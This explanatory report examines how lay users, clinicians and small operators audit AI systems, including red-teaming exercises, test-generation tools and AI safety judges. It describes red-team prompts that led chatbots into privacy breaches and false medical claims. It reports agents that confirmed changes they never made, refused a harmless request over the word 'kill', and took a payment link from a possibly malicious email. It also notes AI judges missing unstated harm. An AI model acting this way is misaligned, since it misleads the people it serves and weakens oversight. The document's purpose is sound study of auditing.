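A third case from Shen and colleagues is less famous but closer to the practice manager's situation. Unhappy guests on the hotel site Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest possible mark for everything, expecting a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. The guests could not talk to one another on the site, but any of them could discover the problem alone by entering different marks and seeing that the total never fell below 2.5. The site later lowered its minimum score to 1.

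Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based audits, in which one example is enough to justify a change, from comparison-based audits, which require a statistical pattern. The Booking.com guests needed only one example because they knew what the lowest score should be, whereas the Yelp owners needed a comparison because any single review might disappear for a good reason.

At the dental practice, one example is a routine check-up booked for a patient who has trouble swallowing. The manager can take that one booking to the vendor. But suppose she suspects that the agent is less helpful to patients with foreign-sounding names, offering 70% of them an appointment within the week, compared with 80% of other patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 290 messages from each group, which would take about 29 hours to test at three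 minutes per message.

She could reduce the work by borrowing the Twitter users' method and sending the same message twice with only the name changed. But the agent's answers might differ by chance, so she would have to repeat each pair before attributing a difference to the name.

### Twenty labels and half an hour

Lam and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel to let one person gather the kind of evidence that usually takes a large group. They tested it on Perspective API, a content filter that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as the *New York Times* have used the filter to reject comments or flag them for human review.

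In the procedure described in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the borderline. The tool then takes about 30 seconds to model the auditor's judgement and predict how she would rate a much larger collection.

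It can do this with so few ratings because the filter's training data includes separate ratings from many people. The tool uses these much as a film service uses ratings from people with similar tastes to recommend films.

The auditor then picks a topic or creates one from a list of words. A chart shows where the filter's scores agree with her predicted ratings and where they differ. She reads examples, selects those that support her case and adds notes for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

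Seventeen people without technical training separately audited a comment filter. They found the same sorts of problems that specialists had already reported, as well as issues that earlier audits had largely overlooked. The filter was too lenient with veiled hatred, which insults a group without using obviously offensive words, and too strict with slurs that the groups they once targeted have reclaimed. Some participants found that it flagged too many comments that merely discussed race or sexual assault.

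Local knowledge should reveal these faults. A member of the group that a slur targets can often tell whether it is an insult or a greeting between friends, which a word list can't settle. Specialists have since found that commercial moderation services block too many reclaimed slurs, which suggests that the participants were right about at least one of their new findings.

Lam and colleagues informally compared the participants' findings with published audits, but did not give a group of specialists the same tool and half-hour. The results show that lay people can add to what specialists have published, though specialists might have found the same problems if they had looked for them.

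The tool also measures the filter against the auditor's own opinion, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean the filter is wrong. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether, so no filter setting could satisfy both groups.

Errors in the predictions could cause false alarms too. Suppose the filter conflicts with the auditor's judgement on 50 of 1,000 comments, and the tool wrongly predicts her judgement on 10% of them. The tool would find 45 of the real conflicts but also report 95 that do not exist. She would still have to read the reported comments carefully to discard the false alarms.

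The practice manager couldn't apply this method directly to her agent. She could rate 20 messages for urgency, but the tool would need thousands of similar messages that other people had already rated. She would also be measuring the agent against her own judgement, which is a poor standard for clinical questions.

### Clinicians who set out to break chatbots

In the audits of Twitter and Yelp, people came across a problem by chance and then investigated it, whereas red teamers set out to find faults by giving a system requests that might make it fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) and *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) each describe a red teaming exercise that brought clinicians together with technical specialists.

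| | Chang and colleagues | Balazadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals | 46 conference participants, 18 with a clinical background |
| Teams | At least one clinician and one technical specialist in each | Three to five people, including at least one clinical expert |
| Models | GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 and, later, GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B |
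| Result | 303 of 1,504 responses inappropriate (20.1%) | 32 prompts that led to a potentially harmful response |
| Follow-up check | Medical students judged every response | Organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later |

Chang and colleagues ran each of the teams' 376 prompts on all four models. Nearly half the prompts (178) produced an inappropriate response from at least one model, but only 12 produced one from all four. The teams wrote difficult prompts to expose weaknesses, so the 20.1% is not the share of bad answers a clinic would see in ordinary use. All four models are also now old.

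People without medical training could recognise some of the models' mistakes. GPT-3.5 gave 30 November as the due date for a patient whose last period began on 1 September, when the right answer is early June. Another model's output said that a patient had never been pregnant, although the note it was given listed a caesarean section.

Other mistakes were obvious only to a clinician. One model ruled out a type of heart attack because a heart trace looked normal, but a medically trained reviewer pointed out that the signs may appear on a later trace. The reviewers also found references to real articles that were unrelated to the claims they were cited for. Chang and colleagues describe many of the bad answers as subtle and slow to check.

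Realistic requests also revealed faults that direct questions did not. GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But it complied when a participant asked it to write a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, which would be left in the lobby of his workplace.

In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, a participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and asked what the operation had achieved. The model reported a significant improvement. The participant knew in advance that this answer would be wrong because the two images were identical.

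The workshop lasted about two hours, so participants spent roughly three combined hours per reported prompt. That modest amount of time suggests a clinic could find some faults in an afternoon. But every team had a clinical expert, and many participants came from computing.

### What did the clinicians add?

Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed realistic cases, including ethically difficult ones, while the more technical participants suggested prompt wordings that tested the models' limits. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, also reports that mixed teams found a wider range of weaknesses.

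Each side plausibly supplied something the other lacked, but neither exercise measured this. A fair test would give clinicians, engineers and mixed teams the same two hours with the same model, and count the confirmed faults each group found. Without that comparison, the exercises show only what mixed teams can do, not what a practice manager could do alone.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 members of the public online to assess written descriptions of 13 public-sector systems, such as software that decides who gets priority for public housing. Participants worked without specialists. They first watched a short video on AI bias, answered questions about it and studied a worked example. They then rated the risk of a mistake and picked the groups the system might harm.

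In 81.5% of responses, people named at least one group the researchers had listed as at risk, but on average they named only about 52% of the listed groups. They usually thought of race and national origin where these were relevant, but identified gender only half the time and parental status 29% of the time. They also named groups, such as veterans, that were not on the list for any system.

Participants rated the more dangerous systems as only slightly riskier. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points for each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale, so the most severe systems would score about half a point higher than the least severe.

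The scoring method could not show whether lay people see what specialists miss. The researchers wrote the list of groups at risk, so any danger that a veteran recognised but they had overlooked would have counted as a mistake. Participants also read descriptions of the systems instead of using them, so they lacked the everyday experience that helped Twitter's users.

### Reports that nobody checked

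These audits are good evidence that lay people find real faults, but not of how often they raise false alarms, because most audits recorded only complaints. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected harmful answers but not adequate ones, so they cannot say how common the harmful ones were.

However, they later ran the prompts again. On the same model, 27 of the 37 faults they retested reappeared (73%). On models that had not produced the original fault, it appeared in 62 of 103 attempts (60%). So most of the reports were not flukes of a single conversation, and many applied to more than one product.

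A repeated answer is not necessarily harmful. If a clinician had been too strict about a vague reply, the model could repeat it in October and the original complaint would still be a false alarm. Chang and colleagues' exercise guarded against this better, because two medical students judged each response and a third settled disagreements.

### What carries over to an agent?

The most transferable finding is that people can recognise a wrong result in any kind of software when they know what the right one should be. The manager knows what a sensible booking looks like, just as the Booking.com guests knew that the lowest marks should give the lowest score. She can also test the agent with a case whose answer she already knows, as the participant with the duplicate X-ray did, by asking it to move an appointment that does not exist and seeing whether it claims to have done so.

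Changing one detail at a time should also work for testing agents, but it is riskier and takes more work than it did on Twitter, where users could post as many pictures as they liked at little risk. Each test of a booking agent may fill a calendar slot or send someone a message, and the manager has to undo the effects afterwards.

Lay people's success at finding offensive labels and bad medical answers is weak evidence that they would notice an agent's hidden actions, because none of these exercises asked them to find a fault of that kind. Twitter's users could see both the full picture and the preview. But if an agent emails one patient's details to another patient's address, the first patient sees nothing, and the manager sees it only if she happens to read the outgoing mail.

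A single operator also lacks a crowd to help spot rare mistakes. If the agent makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 messages, a practice that receives 50 messages a day would see it about once every 200 days, and the manager might dismiss it as a freak event. Across 500 such practices using the same product, it would happen two or three times a day. A shared forum could make the pattern obvious within a week if practices reported the mistakes they saw and recorded how many messages they had handled. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* calls such discoveries by users "far too rare" and attributes this to a lack of skills, time and resources.

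Motives also differ. The Yelp owners believed the software was costing them money, which gave them reason to keep looking for faults and perhaps to see some that weren't there. A manager has reason to give the agent the benefit of the doubt if they chose it, persuaded the dentists to pay for it and no longer have to answer the phone in the evening.

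## Do tools that propose or run the tests help novices?

Software can write tests for managers who can't think of good ones. In small experiments, such tools have helped people find several times as many failures in the same time. However, the strongest results come from testing text filters, not agents that book appointments or send emails. Someone also still has to decide which results count as failures.

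### From a worry to a batch of tests

Most of these tools follow a similar cycle. The dental practice manager might start with the rule that if a patient could need treatment today, the agent must alert a staff member and must not book a routine appointment.

A language model turns the rule into a batch of patient messages. One mentions a swollen cheek, another a tooth knocked out at football, another bleeding two days after an extraction. The batch should also contain messages that need no alert, such as "It's an emergency, I have to cancel tomorrow." Without them, an agent that alerted staff about everything would pass.

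The software sends each message to the agent in a separate conversation and records the reply and any change to the calendar. It should use a copy of the calendar so no test takes a slot from a real patient. The manager then reads the results, or a second model checks each one against her rule.

The model uses the failures to write the next batch of tests. If the agent offers the bleeding patient an appointment next week, the model writes more messages about bleeding to find out how far the fault extends. When the manager then changes the agent's instructions, the software reruns all the earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work.

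The kind of test messages the manager asks for strongly affects how many failures she sees. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) compared three ways of generating comments that a content filter might misjudge, using four simulated users with fixed rules. The filter misjudged only 3% of comments when a model was asked for typical ones, and 50% when the model was asked for ones designed to make the filter fail. The paper's own method, which looks for gaps in the filter's current instructions, raised that to 64%. If the manager asks a chatbot for 20 typical patient messages, she may see 20 good replies and learn very little. Hard cases will show her more failures, but she can't use their number to estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary patients.

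Generated tests can still find realistic faults. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes tests of an assistant that controls a car's lights, fan and climate system. An expert judged all the types of failure realistic. Sometimes the assistant confirmed changes it had never made. It also rejected a request to turn off a light and "kill the fan", probably because of the word "kill". A dental agent with the same faults might confirm a booking that isn't in the calendar, or refuse to help a patient who says his tooth is "killing" him.

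### Finding failures faster

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) provides the best evidence about complete novices. Its 24 participants, all in the US, had no background in programming, data science or machine learning. They looked for harmless political opinions that Perspective API, the comment filter in Lam and colleagues' study, would label toxic.

For five minutes, participants wrote sentences themselves and watched the filter's output change as they typed. For the next ten, they used a tool called AdaTest. A language model wrote many sentences like the ones they had saved, and AdaTest showed them the few that the filter was most likely to get wrong. Participants kept the fair tests, and the model used those to write more.

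Novices found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as they did unaided. They always worked unaided first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a 2.5-fold gain at most, which still leaves a fourfold improvement. In the same paper, ten specialists used AdaTest and an older testing tool in random order and found about five times as many failures with AdaTest.

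Participants were worse at judging tests on other people's behalf. Each also wrote opinions for the political side they disagreed with, and these passed half as often when other people checked whether they might post the sentences themselves. The manager can probably tell whether a generated message sounds like one of her patients, but she may need a dentist to judge whether the symptoms in it are urgent.

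The tenfold gain may not carry over to a booking agent. A text filter can give every sentence a numerical score, which lets AdaTest detect when its suggestions are getting closer to a failure. In a test of another system, four successive suggestions raised the score for a wrong answer from 0 to 0.94. The dental agent either alerts the staff or doesn't, which gives AdaTest less information for choosing its next suggestion. Each test also takes longer, because the agent has to work through several steps while a filter responds almost instantly.

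### Borrowing the experts' strategies

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extended AdaTest into AdaTest++, using the strategies of six researchers who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. AdaTest++ offers five templates that users fill in. One asks for a test in a particular style about a particular subject. Another sets the structure of a sentence and leaves a gap for the model to complete. A dental version might ask for a message in which a patient requests (a routine appointment) and mentions (a serious symptom) in passing.

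Six employees of a technology company each used AdaTest++ for half an hour. They found about 0.8 failures a minute, and 37% of the failures came directly from the tool's templates. They rated most of the new features very useful, but there is no sign that they found more failures as a result. Nobody worked without the templates for comparison, and users of the original AdaTest had found between 0.6 and 2 failures a minute in an earlier study. Five of the six participants had also worked professionally on machine-learning models, so they weren't typical novices.

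The templates did not stop people from choosing tests that would confirm what they already suspected. One participant suspected bias against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed it, but did not look at unbiased sentences about Mormons to see whether the name alone caused the problem. Two others collected arithmetic failures and ignored the sums that the system got right. A tool that can write 200 tests in a minute will write only confirming ones if that is what the manager requests.

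The six people created 27 topics to test between them, and only two of these overlapped. A receptionist and a dentist who each spent half an hour with such a tool might therefore find more than either would alone in an hour.

### Building up a set of tests

When a user marks a response as wrong, Lee and Kahng's tool prompts the user for the reason, generates three similar cases to check whether the reason holds more widely, and proposes a change to the instructions. The tool keeps every test, so the collection grows alongside the instructions.

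Sixteen students in South Korea each spent up to ten minutes with this tool and ten with a plain editor, in varying order. They were writing instructions for a filter that would block abusive comments but allow criticism. With the tool, they marked 93 of 179 test comments as failures. With the editor, where they had to invent the comments themselves, they marked 23 of 86. They found about four times as many failures with the tool in the same time.

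The failures also led to better instructions. Each student later judged 20 new comments, and the instructions they had written with the tool matched their judgements more closely than those they had written in the plain editor (scores of 0.69 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect). This is better evidence than the number of failures found, because many of those could be near-duplicates.

All the students had taken a university course in AI or had equivalent experience, so the practice manager might gain less than they did. In a simulation with fixed rules, the share of correct verdicts on new comments rose from 41% to 52% after one round of changes, but only to 59% after eight.

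*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a related tool for online communities that want to design their own chatbots. The tool searches a bot's instructions for wording that is too vague or too narrow, and for rules that might have unwelcome effects on the community. For each weakness, it writes a message that might expose the problem and runs the bot on it. Another model discards the case if the bot's reply doesn't illustrate the problem. Users vote on whether the replies are good, and must vote on at least one before saving a change.

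If the dental agent's instructions told it to pass on "serious problems", such a tool might write a test message from a patient who has lost a crown and is flying to Spain the next morning. The dentists might disagree about whether that is serious, and it would be better for them to decide before a real patient writes in.

In an online comparison, 90 people each saw five of these cases and five ordinary generated ones, without knowing which were which. Most said the tool's cases revealed more ways to improve the bot. When they rated cases one at a time, the difference was modest, with averages of 4.1 for the tool's cases and 3.5 for the ordinary ones. Then 31 members of six communities on the chat platform Discord used the tool for five days. It wrote 95% of the 800 cases they saved, and 59% of their edits responded to a specific case. All but one of them wanted to keep using it.

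Neither study counted faults, and the Discord trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the finished bots behaved any better. The cases did sometimes affect decisions. One participant said a group hesitated to approve a bot after reading replies that dismissed people's feelings. But these bots only answered single messages, so the trial couldn't reveal faults that develop over several steps.

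| Tool | Who used it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest | 24 people with no technical background | Writing tests unaided, always first | About ten times as many failures per minute |
| AdaTest++ | 6 technology company employees | Nothing | Users found it helpful, no evidence of more failures |
| Lee and Kahng's tool | 16 students with some AI training | Plain editor, in varying order | 5.8 failures per person instead of 1.4, and better instructions |
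| Botender, online comparison | 90 members of online communities | Ordinary generated cases | Users found its cases more revealing, faults not counted |
| Botender, Discord trial | 31 community members | Nothing | Users found it helpful, faults not counted |

### Starting from the agent's tools

All these tools depend on a person to supply the first idea or instructions. SafeAudit, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Who Tests the Testers?*, starts from the list of tools the agent can use. A language model generates realistic sequences of actions and possible failures in each. For example, the dental agent might look up a patient, read the calendar, enter a booking and send a confirmation. It could choose the wrong Mrs Byrne, or book a slot that somebody else has taken since it read the calendar.

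The model then varies the person making the request. One patient might ask for a particular time, while another writes "anything this week, just sort it". In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 25 such patterns for each setting and 20 scenarios for each pattern.

Even with the safety rules drawn from existing tests, the agents behaved unsafely in 5.6% to 78% of SafeAudit's new scenarios, depending on the model and the setting. In a health setting, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 70% of these scenarios, compared with 20% of those written by a model that was simply asked for unsafe cases without working through the steps. SafeAudit's scenarios produced the highest rate of unsafe behavior in 31 of 36 comparisons with two other methods. Newer models behaved unsafely less often. GPT-5's rate ranged from 7% to 13% across five settings and was highest in health.

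In one of the new failures, an agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. A person who checked that the agent had replied to the right email would have seen nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not test SafeAudit with non-specialists, so there is no evidence that the practice manager could set it up or interpret the results. She would need a description of every tool the agent can use and a safe copy of the booking system, and only the vendor could provide those. Someone may also have to read the output closely, as the researcher did in Anthropic's sabotage exercise.

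### Can she trust the auditor?

An operator who relies on an automated auditor has to trust a second AI system to check the first. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) measured how far such trust is justified by comparing the labels of an AI judge, GPT-4.1, with those of two experts. The experts labelled 100 runs of an agent built on GPT-4o as it worked through tasks that might lead it to do harm.

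| Label | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| Safe | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| Never reached the dangerous point | 20.7% | 42.4% |

The judge agreed with the experts about 61% of the time. Someone who labelled every run unsafe without reading any would have agreed with them 72% of the time. The judge identified only half of the unsafe runs, even if every run it called unsafe was unsafe.

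The judge often missed harm that the agent didn't state, such as when the agent carried out an unsafe request without ever saying it had accepted it. The judge also tended to treat a login error as proof that the agent had failed, even when the agent had recovered and continued. A smaller model trained for this kind of judging flagged far more runs as unsafe (81.5%), but still disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of them.

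Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore combine the AI judge with short programs that check what has changed, such as whether a protected file has disappeared. Across seven models, these programs found harm that the judge had missed in 6% to 15% of tasks. They can't, however, detect an agent that tries to do harm and fails. For the dental agent, such a program could check whether a message about a swollen cheek had led to a routine booking, even if the agent's reply sounded sensible. But writing reliable checks often took the researchers several attempts, and the manager can't program.

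Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) report much better judging in *AgentAuditor*. Their system stores examples of past runs with an explanation of why each was safe or unsafe, and retrieves the most similar ones when it judges a new run. Its accuracy on R-Judge, an established test collection, was as high as 96.1%, which they describe as human-level.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the judges worked on different runs and only Luo and colleagues' system had labelled examples to draw on. To use such a system, a dental practice would need a collection of past bookings that a dentist had sorted into safe and unsafe. Even with those labels, "human-level" depends on which humans set the standard. Luo and colleagues' test collection includes separate strict and lenient versions because some cases were ambiguous.

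AI judges may be more dependable when they have a precise requirement to check. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) tested one on software projects with 546 written requirements. The judge agreed with each of three computer science students 76% to 84% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 78% to 88% of the time. Those requirements were not about safety, but "Did the agent alert a member of staff?" is probably also easier for a judge to answer than "Was this safe?"

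### When a poor judge is still useful

An unreliable judge could still save the manager a lot of reading, as long as it misses failures at random. Suppose the dental agent mishandles 1 request in 200 and the software runs 1,200 tests overnight, so six fail on average. If the judge catches half the failures and wrongly flags 4% of the sound results, it will flag about 51 results, including three real failures. Reading those at three minutes each would take the manager about two and a half hours and give her a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Writing and sending enough tests herself to have the same chance would take 30 hours.

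However, the judge in *OpenAgentSafety* was especially likely to miss failures in which the agent did something harmful without mentioning it. If the dental agent fails in this way, the judge could miss all six failures, and 10,000 more tests might not help. The manager would have some protection if she also read a sample of the results the judge passed.

Software that plays the part of the patient has a similar problem. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones when testing agents. A simulated patient might describe the pain clearly and answer every question when a real one would write "it's the back one again" and then stop replying.

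### Standards that change along the way

No tool can apply a standard that the manager hasn't yet worked out. Lee and Kahng cite Shankar and colleagues, who use "criteria drift" to describe how people's standards change as they read results. One of Lee and Kahng's participants said borderline comments led them to consider more detailed criteria. In the AdaTest++ study, people testing a question-answering bot each marked about six answers as "not sure", often because the question had no single right answer.

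This kind of drift can leave an AI judge applying an old standard. In Lee and Kahng's tool, the judge uses the person's earlier labels as examples. Suppose that on Monday the manager labels a next-week appointment for a patient with a broken tooth as acceptable. On Wednesday a dentist tells her a break that exposes the nerve needs attention much sooner. Unless she changes Monday's label, the judge may keep passing the same mistake.

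She might not go back if the judge is usually right. One of Lee and Kahng's participants worried that "some users might give up on thinking for themselves and just automate it". Lee and Kahng did not measure how often people accepted the judge's mistakes, but research on automation bias suggests the worry is reasonable.

Somebody at the practice also has to give the tool the local facts it can't infer and discard test messages that no patient would send. A dentist has to say which symptoms can wait until morning. If the tool reports that the agent mishandled 12 of 60 messages about bleeding, the manager still has to decide what to do.

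## What can small businesses and clinics check in practice, and what does the law ask of them?

A dental practice can limit what its agent does, save its records and switch it off. Under some laws, operators are also expected to notice when an AI system is going wrong. That is much harder, and those laws do little to help operators see how the product works internally.

### Who tests AI in American hospitals?

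The best official figures on how organisations check AI come from American hospitals and mostly concern predictive AI, software that estimates such things as a patient's risk of getting worse. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a report from the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses, so some of this software does work similar to a booking agent's.

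Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82% of the hospitals using these tools had evaluated them for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after deployment. Fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, so these figures make testing look more complete than it was. A hospital that tested two of its ten models for accuracy could still count towards the 82%. The figures also don't show how long the testing took or how thorough it was.

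An analysis of the previous year's survey found less testing. The University of Minnesota reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes these evaluations as local, meaning done by the hospitals themselves. Some of the rise from 61% to 82% may be real, but the two analyses may also have counted different things.

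The 2023 analysis found that richer hospitals, members of larger health systems and hospitals that built their own tools were more likely to test locally. Most hospitals buy at least some of their AI. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* reports that 80% used models from the company that supplied their patient records software, and that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. A dental practice is small and independent and relies on a vendor, so it most resembles the hospitals that were least likely to test.

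Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several bodies were accountable for evaluating their AI. That may bring in more expertise, but it can also lead each body to assume that another has done the evaluation. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) cites differences in the depth of evaluation as a reason for clearer governance. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*, the head of technology at University Hospitals in Cleveland describes sorting proposed AI tools into tiers so that low-risk ones can go ahead quickly. A practice could do the same on one sheet of paper, with questions about opening hours in the lowest-risk tier and messages about pain in the highest-risk tier.

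There is much less evidence about small firms. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, argues that most firms have an opinion on whether their AI is high-risk but few have recorded a decision in writing. It adds that teams often point to an organisational chart when asked for proof of human oversight. These claims are a practitioner's impressions rather than survey findings, but they fit the study of educators' chatbots, in which most builders did all their testing on a single day.

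### What the practice manager can and cannot see

The practice manager can always see the calendar and talk to the agent. What else she can see depends largely on the product and the contract. Each thing she can't see makes one of the four steps of an audit (choosing what to check, producing evidence, recognising a fault and acting on it) harder or impossible.

| What she may lack | Step it blocks | What happens at the practice |
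|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own test results and list of known faults | Choosing what to check | She spends an hour on double bookings, although the vendor already knows that the agent struggles with messages about children |
| A test account with a copy of the calendar | Producing evidence before launch | Every invented emergency takes a real slot, so she stops after five |
| Logs of messages and actions | Producing evidence after launch | She sees Thursday's check-up but not the message about trouble swallowing |
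| The agent's full instructions | Recognising a fault | She takes a bad booking for a one-off slip, when a line in the vendor's instructions causes it every time |
| Notice of version changes | Acting on the result | She keeps the agent because of tests on a version that the vendor has since replaced |

Logs are probably the most valuable item. At 50 messages a day, five days a week, six months of logs would contain about 6,500 messages from real patients. If the agent mishandles 1 in 200, the logs would include about 32 mistakes. She doesn't need to read every message. Searching for "swollen", "bleeding" and "knocked out" would find many of the messages where a mistake matters most, and reading a small random sample would give her some chance of finding emergencies that patients described in other words.

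She can ask for the other items before she signs. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise health organisations to do this. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that buyers should ask how the vendor validated the product and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor can validate it locally. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists other recommended steps, such as requesting model cards (short documents describing a model and its limits) and testing on local data.

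A large hospital group can make those answers a condition of purchase, but a single dental practice has much less bargaining power, and the vendor may refuse to answer. A refusal is still useful, because a practice that cannot get a test account or logs can decide to give the agent fewer tasks.

### The EU AI Act and competent oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it in its work. In the dental example, the vendor is the provider and the practice is the deployer. Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

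A booking agent that only offers open appointment slots is probably not high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so an agent that decides which patients need urgent care might be. IAPP points out that classification depends on a system's purpose and how an organisation uses it, so calling an agent a chatbot doesn't determine whether it is high-risk.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists all the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a clinic whose vendor holds the logs may have none to keep.

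If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If the system were on the high-risk list, a practice that used the agent to help make decisions about patients would also have to tell those patients it was doing so.

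Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the AI Act's provision on automation bias will achieve much by itself. A provider could treat it as a duty to print a warning, and the provider controls only some of the causes of the bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the clinic decides whether the person approving bookings also answers the phone. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes, although the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations.

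Enforcement would be difficult too. One bad approval does not prove automation bias. An expert could look for signs of it in the records, such as a manager approving 50 bookings in two seconds each, but a court would also need to know what the right decision was, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's 80% minimum, but an employer might still judge the process fair.

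### Later dates and a softer training duty

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A practice could therefore buy a copy of an older triage agent in 2028 and have none of the duties above. Vendors update agents often, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

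The amendment also weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy, which applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support" its development, considering people's knowledge and the setting, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the amendment, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

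A one-hour staff session might now be enough for a dental practice to meet the legal requirement. That is realistic for a small employer, but completing the session doesn't show that staff can find faults. Even after a 20-hour course, the physicians in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to wrong AI advice.

The amendment could also help a practice that suspects bias, because it lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for harmful bias when other data isn't enough. The check is optional, and deployers that run one must meet strict conditions, including security measures and deleting the data afterwards.

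Under the amendment, when a company takes over as provider, for example by turning somebody else's ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known failure modes and give it technical access for testing. A dental practice that started using a general scheduling agent to triage emergencies might become the provider in this way, with a provider's duties as well as its rights. The vendor can avoid having to help by stating clearly that customers must not put the product to high-risk use. The provision gives no such access to a practice that uses the product as sold, even though its manager needs a list of known failures to choose her tests.

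### American rules for users of AI

The United States has no equivalent federal law for everyone who uses AI, but a 2024 regulation from HHS, the federal health department, applies to many clinics. It bans health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The American College of Radiology reports that these programmes had to comply by 1 May 2025 and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools.

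Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the HHS rule covers anything that supports clinical decisions affecting patient care, even a paper flowchart used for triage. The rule could cover an agent that judges how urgent a toothache is, but probably not one that only finds free appointments.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the same regulation that concerned gender identity, but the June notice listing those parts does not include the section on decision support tools (Federal Register, 2026). It is less certain how actively the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology says that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the department have made the government's intentions unclear.

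Colorado has gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law drops a general duty of care and yearly impact assessments, but retains duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records when an automated system helps to make important decisions about people.

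The new law lets someone who receives an unfavourable decision ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed.

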